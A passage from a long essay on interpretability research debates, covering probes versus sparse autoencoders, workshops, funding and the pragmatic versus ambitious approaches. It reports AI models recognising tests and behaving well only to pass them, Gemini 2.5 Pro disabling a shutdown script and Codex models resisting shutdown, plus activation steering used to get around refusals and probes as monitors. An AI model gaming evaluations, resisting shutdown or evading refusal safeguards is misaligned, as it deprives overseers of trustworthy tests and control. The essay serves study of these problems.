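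Marks also distinguished two lessons that researchers can draw when a simple method beats an SAE. One is that the SAE was less impressive than it seemed, and the other is that the task never needed interpretability. He thought that a win for a linear probe usually supports the second lesson, because using a probe only to classify inputs, without examining the direction it has found, isn't interpretation.

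Whether the success of probes counts in favour of interpretability therefore depends on how interpretability is defined. Nanda counts such results, and describes a project in which ambitious reverse engineering was useless but subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another worked. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and described them as simple, boring and effective. The definition makes no difference to a developer choosing a monitor, but it matters to anyone deciding how much research on mechanisms to fund, because a probe can work without anyone understanding the model.

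### Three cases from the 2025 workshop

The programme of the Actionable Interpretability workshop included a talk on probes as monitors. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Blandfort and colleagues, 2025) aimed to identify chatbot conversations in which a great deal is at stake. Using Llama 3.3 70B, it compared probes with monitors that need much more computing power. A probe can reuse the activations a model already computes while writing a reply, so it adds almost no computation. The main design choice is how to combine the scores for all the words in a conversation, since one alarming sentence may appear among hundreds of harmless ones.

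McKenzie and colleagues also combined the two kinds of monitor. As a hypothetical example of how this can help, suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are high-stakes, and a strong monitor costs one cent per conversation and recognises 95% of the high-stakes ones.

| Arrangement | Conversations the strong monitor reads | Daily cost | High-stakes cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
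| Strong monitor alone | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | 950 |
| Probe passes on the most suspicious 2%, which include 900 of the 1,000 | 20,000 | $200 | 855 |

The company misses 95 more cases but saves $9,800 a day, which it could spend on a better monitor for the remaining 20,000 conversations. A comparison of accuracy alone would rank the probe lower because it would leave out this saving. Only someone with access to the activations can use the probe.

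Another of the workshop's talks concerned inputs unlike the ones researchers have tested. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. Their tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. They used two methods, which the network that adds three numbers can illustrate:

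- Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model is using the expected intermediate quantity on this input. If swapping the activations of L₁ doesn't change the total as it should, the network has probably not stored the sum of the first two numbers there, and its answer is suspect.
- Value probing reads the quantity itself. If L₁ holds 4 when the first two numbers are 1 and 2, the total will probably be wrong.

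Both worked well on familiar data, and on unfamiliar data they outperformed methods that relied on features chosen without regard to their causal role. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, restricting a probe to a few meaningful features made it worse on unfamiliar prompts. Two differences may explain the apparent conflict. SAE features are learned for reconstructing activations, as Geiger had complained at MINT, whereas Huang and colleagues started from quantities that play a distinctive part in producing the answer. Researchers also know which intermediate sum a network needs for addition, but they have no comparable algorithm for recognizing harmful intent. Causal knowledge may therefore help most where researchers can already guess the algorithm.

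The workshop also had several posters about refusal, in which a model declines a request. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues presented *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). According to the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, another poster used sparse features to reduce excessive refusals, and a third changed a model's activations to get around refusals. Attackers as well as developers can therefore use this kind of steering, at least where they have access to the activations.

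Steering a model towards refusal can also make it refuse harmless requests, which matters more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and steering raises the share of them that the model refuses from 60% to 90%, or 15 more requests. If steering also makes the model refuse an extra 2% of the 9,950 harmless requests, it refuses 199 more of them, about 13 for every additional harmful request it stops. AxBench gives some reason to expect side effects, because stronger steering reduced instruction-following with every method that Wu and colleagues tested. A developer could avoid most of the mistaken refusals by steering only the requests that a probe has flagged. But much of the benefit would then come from the probe, so the fair baseline would be a probe followed by a standard refusal message.

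One poster focused on the comparison with simpler methods. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed judging deception probes by their "black-to-white" boost, the improvement over a text-only monitor that comes from also using the model's internals.

### Interpretability in release decisions

AI developers publish system cards, which describe a model and the tests it went through before release. A developer's statement in a system card that interpretability informed the release decision can establish that staff examined the model's internals and took the findings into account. The statement alone cannot show that the analysis added anything to ordinary tests of behaviour, because readers don't know what the staff would have decided without it. Outsiders can rarely repeat the analysis, since they would need the model's weights. In the audit of Claude that Orgad and colleagues rated highly,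 the developer that ran the analysis also made the decision.

An independent test needs a case with a known right answer. Researchers can create one through an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask investigators to find it. Marks helped run one and reported that searching text by meaning was a good baseline for the SAE-based approach. The lesson he drew was almost entirely that interpretability was less necessary for this task than he had thought. However, this search requires the training data, which a developer has. An outside auditor may have only the model, and the SAE-based approach, which reads activations, could still offer that auditor a gain.

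Smith and colleagues nevertheless named auditing as one of the few areas where SAEs showed promise. An auditing game can also be used to check a system card's claims. If a developer planted several flaws in a model and had two teams look for them, one with access to the model's internals and one without, the difference between their results would measure what interpretability adds.

### Baselines for future models

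Many interpretability researchers do not expect their methods to beat a prompt today. They are preparing for models that may be harder to control or trust, for which today's baselines could be the wrong comparison. Prompting works because developers have trained the model to follow instructions, which is why Jørgensen and Hansen wrote that it "can seem unfair" as a baseline for steering. It would work much less well on a model that followed instructions only when doing so suited its own aims. Another participant in the discussion with Marks similarly said that researchers can answer many questions about why a model did something just by testing its behaviour, but that this may not last as models become more capable.

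Marks gave a more specific reason to expect the baselines to fail. One model might learn to give the answer its human supervisor believes to be right, while another learns to give the answer it has worked out itself. The two models give the same answer whenever the supervisor is correct. Nobody can train a probe to tell them apart on such cases, because no labelled examples show the difference. An explanation of how the model reaches its answer might still reveal it.

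Marks and his colleagues had tried something like this on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features that represented gender, without using any data that separated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had expected and that he should be less confident the method would work on harder ones, though he still thought the argument for it was sound. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up much in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

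The experiments at Google DeepMind were based on the most direct reply to the objection, that a method with a future should already be able to do something new. Marks, who defended SAEs on other points, agreed, writing that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even vague and approximate interpretability should be useful now. The baselines are also improving. On AxBench, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 for the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 for the larger one, while SAE features stayed at about 0.17 and ReFT-r1 fell slightly. Two models from one family are weak evidence of a trend, but the results show no sign of steering overtaking prompting as models grow.

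The reply has a weak point, since a method could be useless on cooperative models and valuable on deceptive ones. But without the baseline, researchers could not tell a promising method from one that will never work. They can instead compare methods on tasks that resemble the future they are worried about, by training a model to hide something, withholding the labelled data that a probe would need, or forbidding investigators to ask the model directly. Smith and colleagues planned to work on models deliberately trained to deceive. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* allows that some future kind of SAE might help people monitor and control models, but separates that hope from the belief that current SAEs are good.

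## Whether understanding needs a use

At the panel that closed the Actionable Interpretability workshop in July 2025, someone asked how researchers could show the value of interpretability to fields such as computer vision and language processing, where many people doubt that it is useful. According to one attendee's account, published a few days later, a panellist replied that there was no need to convince anyone, and that people who did not believe in the scientific understanding interpretability promised could "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, and then every panellist admitted that the matter was more nuanced.

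This is one attendee's recollection of a facetious remark by an unnamed panellist. The attendee works on additive models like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia. The attendee thought the remark seemed to contradict the workshop's theme, but admitted to often not caring about actionability when working on the theory of such models.

The question reflected real doubts about the field. Three weeks later, Christopher Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) described an awkward time for interpretability, when success stories were multiplying but researchers were used to responses that ranged "from skepticism to dismissal".

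### What machines know and what people know

Been Kim of Google DeepMind had opened the day with her talk *Agentic Interpretability and Neologism* (2025). As the attendee described it, she used two overlapping sets, M for what machines understand and H for what people understand. Kim called the movement of knowledge from M to H interpretability. She suggested "controllability" for the opposite direction, which brings a machine's representations closer to human understanding.

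The pneumonia project moved knowledge in both directions. The readable asthma rule showed people something the models had learned (M to H), and a doctor who redraws the asthma term by hand puts medical knowledge into the model (H to M).

On this view, interpretability can serve an outside purpose even if nobody changes the model. Grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's concepts, for example, gained something useful for their own chess. Knowledge about the model itself, such as where a network stores a partial sum, is harder to justify when no decision depends on it.

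An explanation can also go unused for reasons unrelated to its quality. The attendee noted that Eric Wong's examples came from work with two experts in astronomy and three in healthcare, and thought a shortage of such collaborators was the main reason explanations of this kind led to so little action.

### Purpose and evidence

People who want interpretability to be useful may be making either of two claims. The first is that research on models is worth doing because of what people can do with the results. The second is that if people act on an explanation and get the result it predicts, they have a reason to think it is true.

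A researcher can test explanations by their predictions without making prediction the main goal. Atticus Geiger helped devise the swapping experiments, which test explanations this way. But in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, he said he didn't really consider prediction and control the core idea of mechanistic interpretability, which its researchers often describe as basic science. A developer who adds a steering vector because it makes a chatbot politer has the opposite priorities and doesn't need to know why the vector works.

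Supporters of actionability make a claim about purpose and a claim about evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), the blog companion to the position paper by Orgad and colleagues, makes the first when it proposes judging research by the decisions and improvements it makes possible. The second is that a successful action shows an explanation is not an artefact.

### The pragmatic argument

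The fullest case for use as a test is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published around the start of December 2025. The team had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. Its argument has five main premises:

1. The team's priority is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, turns out well.
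2. The research should pay off within about ten years. The team gives extra weight to the next two to five, because it thinks AGI could arrive that soon.
3. Long-term progress consists of shorter steps, and researchers who get feedback on each step move faster.
4. Researchers can easily persuade themselves that they are making progress when they aren't.
5. Ambitious reverse engineering has been disappointing, while partial understanding has already produced useful results.

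The team concluded that the next researcher to choose a direction should probably choose a pragmatic one, which is a weaker claim than saying that all researchers should. The team called ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and did not want that work to stop.

A pragmatic project starts with a "North Star", a meaningful goal on the way to safe AGI. Researchers then choose a **proxy task**, a measurable task on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and invent new ones only when those fail.

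The team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the usual tests fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

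Here the North Star was to stop models from acting differently when they are being tested, and the proxy task was to suppress that behaviour in one current model. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Nanda's team calls the result a use of model internals rather than interpretation. It therefore supports the claim about purpose but doesn't show that anyone had explained the model.

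But the 8% figure matters only if the vector represents what the researchers thought it did. If it also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused some of the bad behaviour the tests detected. Nanda's team raised this possibility and thought it unlikely. A company deciding whether to release a model would need to know whether 8% was the model's hidden rate of misbehaviour or a side effect of steering. A developer who steers a chatbot to make it politer can judge the method by its results, but using steering to measure misbehaviour also requires interpreting the vector correctly.

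### Which premises carry the argument

The first two premises concern purpose, and someone who rejects both has much less reason to choose problems as the team does. The team acknowledged that a researcher who wants a scientific understanding of networks probably has less need of a North Star. It wrote that such a researcher should still check insights against objective tasks, so the fourth premise applies to everyone.

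The same division explains why the team did not adopt an existing term. Sam Marks had argued for validating progress in interpretability with downstream applications. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes proxy tasks as extremely similar to this, but adds the North Star because a downstream task helps to produce insights that are true but not necessarily important. Someone could predict exactly how a model chooses between "a" and "an", and pass a strict test of the explanation, without making any future system safer.

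The conclusion about the next researcher also holds only if too few people already work pragmatically. Nanda's team believed that most researchers prefer work driven by curiosity, but it called it fair to question whether ambitious reverse engineering was overcrowded, and said the answer was hard to tell. Nobody has published a count, so this premise rests on the team's impression.

### Curiosity and payoffs that nobody can foresee

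In December 2025, David Bau defended curiosity-driven research on the grounds that researchers don't know in advance which techniques will prove useful. If he is right, choosing problems by their likely use could exclude the most valuable work.

The dispute predates the workshops. In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticised the usual accounts of how the field might make a difference. Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new research, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine in advance. One reply to Nanda's team made the same point by asking readers to picture Newton or Darwin trying to forecast a theory's effects before inventing it, while considering only plans that would work within ten years.

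A useful machine can also come before the science that explains it. Dean Ball recalled in *The Beauty of Something Grown* that people knew steam engines worked long before they knew why, and that their inquiries led to thermodynamics. Language models are in a similar position, so research on a practical problem with them might also lead to a theory.

The team accepted much of the objection. It agreed that the best insights may come from undirected exploration and that some fraction of the field should pursue it, though its own members disagreed about how much. But it wanted researchers to start exploratory projects in a promising setting and to stop after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, to look for a task that could validate what they had found. If there was none, they should usually move on, or extend the period once.

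Whether such a limit helps depends on how early a good idea shows promise. As an invented example, suppose a research group has 1,300 working weeks, and one idea in 100 would become a breakthrough after 26 weeks while the rest lead nowhere. Without a limit, the group finishes 50 ideas and can expect half a breakthrough. With a limit, it spends two weeks on each idea and continues only with those that look promising, including 10% of the bad ones.

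| Breakthroughs that look promising after two weeks | Ideas tried | Expected breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 289 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 294 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 295 | 0.3 |

The break-even point is about 17%. Above it, the time saved on bad ideas outweighs the loss of good ones. At 10%, good ideas look no better than bad ones after two weeks, so the group wastes its time checking. Bau's point is strongest if breakthroughs in interpretability usually look like failures for months. Both sides have given examples, but neither has measured how often this happens.

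Curiosity does not guarantee a good outcome either. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that it had driven much of the progress in AI that now worries safety researchers. That objection depends on the view that research should serve safety, so it would not persuade the panellist who valued understanding for its own sake.

### The danger of serving two masters

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argued that the mixed approach can fail in two ways. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then get worse results than a simpler baseline. They also cannot pursue understanding for its own sake, because they choose which projects to continue based on a metric. The post advised committing either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

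The criticism fits a project that picks an interpretability method first and then looks for a benchmark the method might do well on. It fits the team's advice less well, because trying prompting first avoids much of the extra work and researchers need not follow the metric at every stage. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, for example, explores an interesting question with whatever tools seem helpful until they understand what is going on. Lindsey told Nanda's team that he found objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and that he was wary of focusing on them too much.

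Nanda's team considered Lindsey's group unusually successful at this and thought most readers should stay closer to the tasks. That may be right for beginners, but the example shows that a group can do exploratory work and still test its conclusions.

The team itself described another risk of using a fixed task, Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore told researchers to keep asking how the proxy task might differ from the real goal, and to change the task when it does.

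### When a success is evidence of truth

The claim about evidence depends on how often a wrong explanation would succeed. If *p* is the probability that an explanation is right before the test, *a* the chance of success if it is right and *b* the chance if it is wrong, then

probability after a success = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a researcher starts out 30% sure of an explanation. The table uses invented values of *a* and *b* for three kinds of test.

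| Test | Success if right (*a*) | Success if wrong (*b*) | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an exact, surprising output | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Change behaviour in a way many interventions could | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Beat a well-written prompt | 5% | 2% | 52% | 29% |

The swapping experiments on the adding network nearly fit the first row. Editing attention heads to make Alpaca more truthful belongs in the second row, because edits to random heads often worked just as well.

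The last row shows why beating a baseline is different. Even a correct explanation will rarely lead to a method that works better than a prompt, so a loss gives the researcher almost no evidence about whether the explanation is true. It does give a developer a strong reason not to use the method. Baselines therefore mostly test whether a method is useful, and only a win is much evidence that the explanation is true.

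Nanda's team formed its view about evidence while working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In hindsight, the team thought it had learned little from improving reconstruction scores about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of any activation. Zero error would have been impressive, but nobody knew what a smaller, non-zero error meant. The team learned more from the experiments on harmful requests, because those experiments tested a prediction that could fail.

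A proxy task does not have to be practical. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows any prediction that follows from an explanation and could turn out wrong, as long as the explanation matters for the North Star. For instance, if a single direction in the activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. Another test is to find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively.

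The team's own study of shutdown resistance shows how far such a test can go without access to a model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and had been told that the computer would shut down before the work was done. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation.

The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused. It could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. If confusion was the cause, a clearer instruction should remove the behaviour. When they added to the instructions that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

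That is fairly good evidence, since a model determined to avoid shutdown would have had a reason to ignore the new instruction too. It is not conclusive, because a model with some preference for staying on might also obey a sufficiently firm order. The research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation for Gemini does not cover every model. Nanda's team could not look inside the Codex models to find out why.

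So practical use is one source of evidence among several. Swapping activations provides another, though it has no practical purpose. The camps disagree about this less than their slogans suggest, because Nanda's team accepts successful predictions as evidence and ambitious researchers have long demanded them. They still disagree about which models to study. Nanda's team does not consider toy networks or GPT-2 small reliably useful to study, because the findings may be quirks that do not carry over to advanced models, and it holds projects on them to a higher standard. But in toy networks, researchers can know the right answer. Shi and colleagues could check their tests on compiled networks because those networks were built from known programs.

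### The case for full understanding

Ambitious interpretability aims to understand a network completely. Its defenders say that the field has made steady progress towards simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, and that claims that the approach is dead are exaggerated. Besides curiosity, there is a practical reason to pursue it. A full account of a network could reveal a problem that nobody had thought to test for, whereas researchers can design a proxy task only for a problem they have already identified.

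Nanda's team was sceptical for technical reasons, including superposition and backup components that make causal experiments harder to interpret. Modern models also produce long chains of reasoning and call other software, which adds steps to the algorithm researchers would have to recover. Larger SAEs keep capturing concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error, so that error is not just noise.

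The team sees the network as having some clear structure that accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules that also matter for performance. Most successes so far have come from the clear structure. That may be enough for many practical purposes, but not for a researcher who wants to rule out a hidden danger, which could lie in the tail.

Nanda's team also proposed judging ambitious work by its results on tasks instead of by its reconstruction error. This asks ambitious researchers to accept the rival camp's standard, but that standard is fairly broad because predictions count as tasks. It would be unreasonable only if it counted nothing but quick practical gains, since a partial map of a network may be of little use until someone completes it.

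The ambitious side's most discussed result came in 2026 from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *I Can See Everything*, he claimed that most neurons in large language models are readable. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) had one main job, often with small related offshoots. He argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that neurons that seemed to pack together arbitrary concepts were mostly generalising from one concept to related ones.

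Some people at OpenAI greeted the claim as a historic moment, while several interpretability researchers called it fine and no more. *I Can See Everything* argues that the work is important if it holds up, but that it does not mean anyone will soon solve interpretability, and that the 90% figure is not comparable to an earlier figure of 1.7%. Ball was much more excited, but warned in *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata could be wrong about the result or about what it means.

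Even if 90% of poles are readable, that falls short of the ambitious goal. If the readable poles were spread at random, researchers could read every pole behind a behaviour that depended on five poles about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and about 12% of the time for one that depended on 20. Researchers who know what a neuron responds to also may not know how the rest of the network uses it, as the probe on the restaurant network illustrated. A pragmatic researcher could still do a lot with 18 readable poles out of 20.

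Theorists have also continued their work. *statistical physics for ambitious interpretability* describes a workshop with talks on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, and on the features a network needs for algebraic tasks. It would be hard to name a proxy task on a current chatbot for work like this.

### The dispute at the third mechanistic workshop

The organisers of the third Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held in Seoul in July 2026, wrote in their ICML abstract that the programme was designed to foster debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches, alongside new methods. The workshop's site listed six organisers, including Nanda, the best-known advocate of the pragmatic approach. Four of the six had also helped run the San Diego workshop.

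*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) did not require submissions to meet either camp's standard. It welcomed work on all aspects of the subject, from tools and applications to evaluations and theoretical foundations. Its statement of purpose gave reasons from both camps. It described understanding the mechanisms behind networks' decisions as a fundamental scientific challenge, and warned that many of the deepest mysteries in machine learning may stay out of reach if researchers cannot look inside the networks. It also gave practical reasons, such as ensuring reliability and detecting deceptive behaviour.

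The dispute changed what authors would hear discussed more than what they could submit. A paper that recovered an algorithm with no foreseeable application was as welcome as one presenting a probe that detects misuse with little compute.

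## Whether the workshops marked a split between safety and applications

Researchers who agree that interpretability should be useful can disagree about what it should be useful for. Some want it to prevent AI systems from causing harm, and worry most about future systems that people may be unable to control. Others also want better medical predictions, cheaper models and products that make fewer mistakes. Judging by the workshops' names, the field might seem to have split along this line, with the mechanistic workshops on the safety side and Actionable Interpretability on the applied side.

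Whether it did depends on what a split would be:

| Sense of "split" | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| Different motives | Some organisers write only about harms to prevent, and others only about uses |
| Different people | Few researchers take part in events on both sides |
| Different methods | Researchers who work on safety use techniques that the others don't |
| Different standards of evidence | A result that satisfies one group does not satisfy the other |

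A split in one sense does not imply a split in the others. For example, two people can use the same method for different reasons.

### Motives in the organisers' own words

MINT's organisers opened their NeurIPS abstract with the concern that foundation models may generate undesirable content, perpetuate biases and promote harmful behaviour. The organisers of the 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop expressed a related worry, writing that people know "concerningly little" about how models work, which makes it hard to rely on them in high-stakes situations.

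The word "safety" does not appear in that introduction or in the call for papers that follows it. It does appear in the introduction to the Interpretable AI workshop, the event most closely associated with hospitals and courts. Its organisers wrote that interpretability can help ensure safety and align models with human intentions.

The table compares these texts with later ones, including the website for the 2026 Actionable Interpretability workshop and the abstract for the third mechanistic workshop on ICML's site.

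| Workshop | Harms or risks | Uses or other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic, 2024 | Undesirable behaviour, sycophancy, jailbreaks | Real-world tasks, exchange with neuroscience |
| MINT, 2024 | Toxic content, bias, misuse | Adapting models cheaply to specific tasks |
| Interpretable AI, 2024 | Bias, unsafe or misaligned models | Healthcare, lending, physics, materials science |
| Actionable, 2025 | Hallucination, bias, adversarial attacks | Healthcare, finance, cybersecurity, new architectures |
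| Actionable, 2026 | Poor alignment and robustness | Real-world applications |
| Mechanistic, 2026 | Problems for safety | Scientific understanding |

All the workshops' organisers mentioned both safety and applications. They differed more in the harms they had in mind. At Interpretable AI the harm was usually a wrong decision about one patient, defendant or borrower, and at MINT it was harmful text.

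Organisers write a call for a wide audience, so it may leave out their narrower aims. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind prioritises making artificial general intelligence turn out well, but the 2024 call he helped issue does not mention this goal. The organisers also advertised the workshop on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Even there, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, they welcomed anything that helped towards a principled understanding of models. The calls therefore provide little evidence of a split in motives, but they are unlikely to show disagreement between individual researchers.

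### Safety as the only goal

Orgad and colleagues describe a disagreement that the calls do not mention. Some researchers argue that interpretability should serve only safety, and that performance improvements are a "dual use" problem, meaning that the same finding can do good or harm. Orgad and colleagues cite Nanda and Marks for the safety-only view. This may overstate Nanda's position, since Nanda's team accepted that other researchers may simply want to understand networks.

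For the dual-use objection, they cite three blog posts from 2023, including *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* by So8res. The worry is that people who understand how a model works can build a more capable one. If capabilities then advance faster, researchers have less time to learn how to control the resulting models. Publishing a finding could therefore leave the world less safe, even if it also helps safety researchers.

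The best example of such a finding is the research on induction heads, which influenced the language model Mamba and which Orgad and colleagues count as a success. They also hope that interpretability will show developers which changes to a model's architecture are worth trying, saving labour and computing power and speeding up progress. Faster progress is a disadvantage for someone who wants more time to make AI safe.

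The disagreement turns largely on a quantity that nobody can measure:

net effect = months of safety work saved − months by which dangerous systems arrive sooner

Suppose one finding helps auditors detect deception. It saves six months of safety work and brings dangerous systems one month closer, for a net gain of five months. Another finding only makes training cheaper. It saves no safety work and also brings dangerous systems one month closer, for a net loss of one month.

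Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader framework centred on the people who use AI, covering both safety and performance. One argument for it is that many findings serve both purposes. For example, a developer who learns why a model invents facts can make it safer and more useful with the same change. The formula also leaves out benefits unrelated to dangerous systems, such as a hospital's decision not to send home patients with asthma.

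Another reply to the dual-use objection is that interpretability has little effect on capabilities at present. If prompting and fine-tuning usually steer models better than interpretability methods do, interpretability is probably not speeding up the field much. But the objection is about what happens if the research succeeds. Anyone who expects interpretability to become powerful enough to make advanced AI safe should also expect it to help people build advanced AI.

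The objection is therefore strongest against work on architectures and cheaper training, and much weaker against monitors for dangerous conversations or audits of clinical models. It is a reason to choose projects carefully but not to avoid applications altogether. It also did not stop the two sides from meeting in 2025, when Marks sat on the panel at the Actionable Interpretability workshop.

### Who funded the position paper

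Twelve people wrote the position paper: the workshop's seven organisers, two of its invited speakers, two of its panellists and Isabelle Lee of the University of Southern California. Their funding came from both safety and other sources. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge these grants, among others:

- Lee and Naomi Saphra have a technical AI safety grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It came through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.
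- Byron Wallace, who spoke about healthcare, has support from Coefficient Giving and the US National Science Foundation.
- Eric Wong, who spoke about explanations for experts, has support from the National Science Foundation and from a programme on "Safe and Explainable AI" at ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research.
- Marius Mosbach has grants from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, one of them with Samsung.

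A gift from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation, which established Harvard's Kempner Institute, also supported the work.

A safety grant thus helped fund two authors whose paper argues against treating safety as the only goal, and money for health research supported work on safe AI. Acknowledgements are a rough guide, though, because they don't show what the funders hoped to get from this paper and can be incomplete. An earlier draft by Orgad and colleagues mentioned neither ARPA-H nor Saphra's share of the safety grant.

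### The same names on different programmes

The five workshops' programmes name 57 people as organisers, invited speakers or panellists. Twelve of them appear at more than one event. Three of the twelve, Lawrence Chan, Kayo Yin and Chris Olah, appear only at the two mechanistic workshops, which belong to the same series. The other nine connect different series:

| Person | Mechanistic 2024 | MINT 2024 | Interpretable AI 2024 | Actionable 2025 | Mechanistic 2025 |
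|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | organiser | panellist | speaker | | organiser |
| Atticus Geiger | organiser, panellist | speaker, panellist | | | organiser |
| Fazl Barez | organiser | | | panellist | organiser |
| Mor Geva | organiser | | | organiser | |
| Naomi Saphra | panellist | | | panellist | |
| David Bau | speaker | | panellist | | |
| Sarah Wiegreffe | | | | organiser | organiser |
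| Been Kim | | | | speaker | speaker |
| Sarah Schwettmann | | | | speaker | speaker |

Six of the 15 people with a role at Actionable Interpretability also had one at a mechanistic workshop. Kim and Schwettmann, two of the three invited speakers at the mechanistic workshop in San Diego, had spoken at Actionable Interpretability less than five months earlier. The San Diego organisers would probably have looked elsewhere for speakers if Actionable Interpretability had been a breakaway from the mechanistic workshops.

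The clearest gap is between Interpretable AI and the other four workshops. Of the 18 people with a role at Interpretable AI, only Nanda and Bau also had one at any of the others. Rudin and Caruana, the best-known advocates of readable models, had roles only there, and neither is named on any of the posters that ICML lists for Actionable Interpretability.

MINT and Actionable Interpretability had no organisers, speakers or panellists in common, but at least nine people who presented work at MINT co-wrote posters for the later workshop. They include David Krueger and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, who worked on steering vectors for MINT and then helped develop the probes for high-stakes conversations.

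At least eight researchers with posters at NeurIPS's *Interpretable AI* workshop also had posters at Actionable Interpretability. One of them, Harsha Nori, co-wrote a poster with Caruana in 2024 and, in 2025, the work on steering a model to refuse requests. Two organisers of Interpretable AI, Yadav and Chaudhuri, also had a poster at the 2025 workshop. So researchers from the readable-model tradition took part in that workshop, but mostly not as invited speakers.

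These counts have several weaknesses. A name on a programme doesn't show what someone believes. Organisers also mix speakers on purpose, since ICML advises them that a diverse group is more likely to bring surprising viewpoints. According to NeurIPS (2025), the conference doesn't pay travel costs for workshop speakers or organisers, so the same people may appear repeatedly because they would be attending anyway.

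A few people also account for many of the links. Without Nanda, who appears at four of the five events, only Geiger would connect MINT to another workshop and only Bau would connect Interpretable AI to another. The link between Actionable Interpretability and the mechanistic workshops does not depend on Nanda. It consists of six people, or five without Wiegreffe, whom one list of the San Diego organisers omits. Nobody has comparable records for ordinary attendees, who far outnumbered the people on the programmes.

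### What the posters were about

The posters at Actionable Interpretability are a better guide to what people worked on. ICML lists 89: 36 in the first session, 31 in the second and 22 with no session. A simple rule sorts them by title:

- Safety: the title mentions safety, deception, misalignment, refusals, detoxification, high-stakes conversations or a model's awareness that it is being tested.
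- Medical or scientific: the title mentions a medical or scientific subject, or its data, such as patients, radiology, drug doses or brain recordings.
- Unclear: the title fits both of these groups, or mentions a problem that matters for safety but also for other reasons.
- General: all other titles, whether the work improves models or only studies them.

| Group | Posters | Share | Titles that mention steering, probes or sparse features |
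|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 12 | 13% | 8 |
| Medical or scientific | 5 | 6% | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 16% | 5 |
| General | 58 | 65% | 10 |

Most of the unclear cases could reasonably count as safety. Four are about unlearning, or making a trained model forget something. Three are about bias, and three are about hallucinations or whether models explain themselves honestly. Two are about finding topics that a model will not discuss or knowledge that it does not reveal. One is about explanations that lead people to respond in ways that do not harm them. The last is about demographic information that persists in models of X-ray images, which concerns both fairness and medicine.

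Orgad and colleagues discuss unlearning under safety, and counting it that way would raise the number of safety posters from 12 to 16. Counting every poster with an unclear title as safety would raise the number to 26, or 29% of the total. Even then, most of the posters would be about neither safety nor medicine or science.

The choice of list makes little difference. The poster list on the site of the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) has 82 different titles, seven fewer than ICML's list. Under the same rule, 10 are on safety, 5 are medical or scientific, 12 are unclear and 55 are general.

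However, a title is weak evidence of motive. Nanda co-wrote three of the posters. One, on emergent misalignment, falls under safety. Another, on getting models to reveal hidden knowledge, is unclear. The third, on what happens inside a reasoning model just before it writes "wait", falls in the general group, although Nanda's team may well have seen it as safety research. The general group also includes many studies with no obvious application, such as one on the order in which a model settles on its most likely next words. The 65% is therefore not the share of people who wanted better products.

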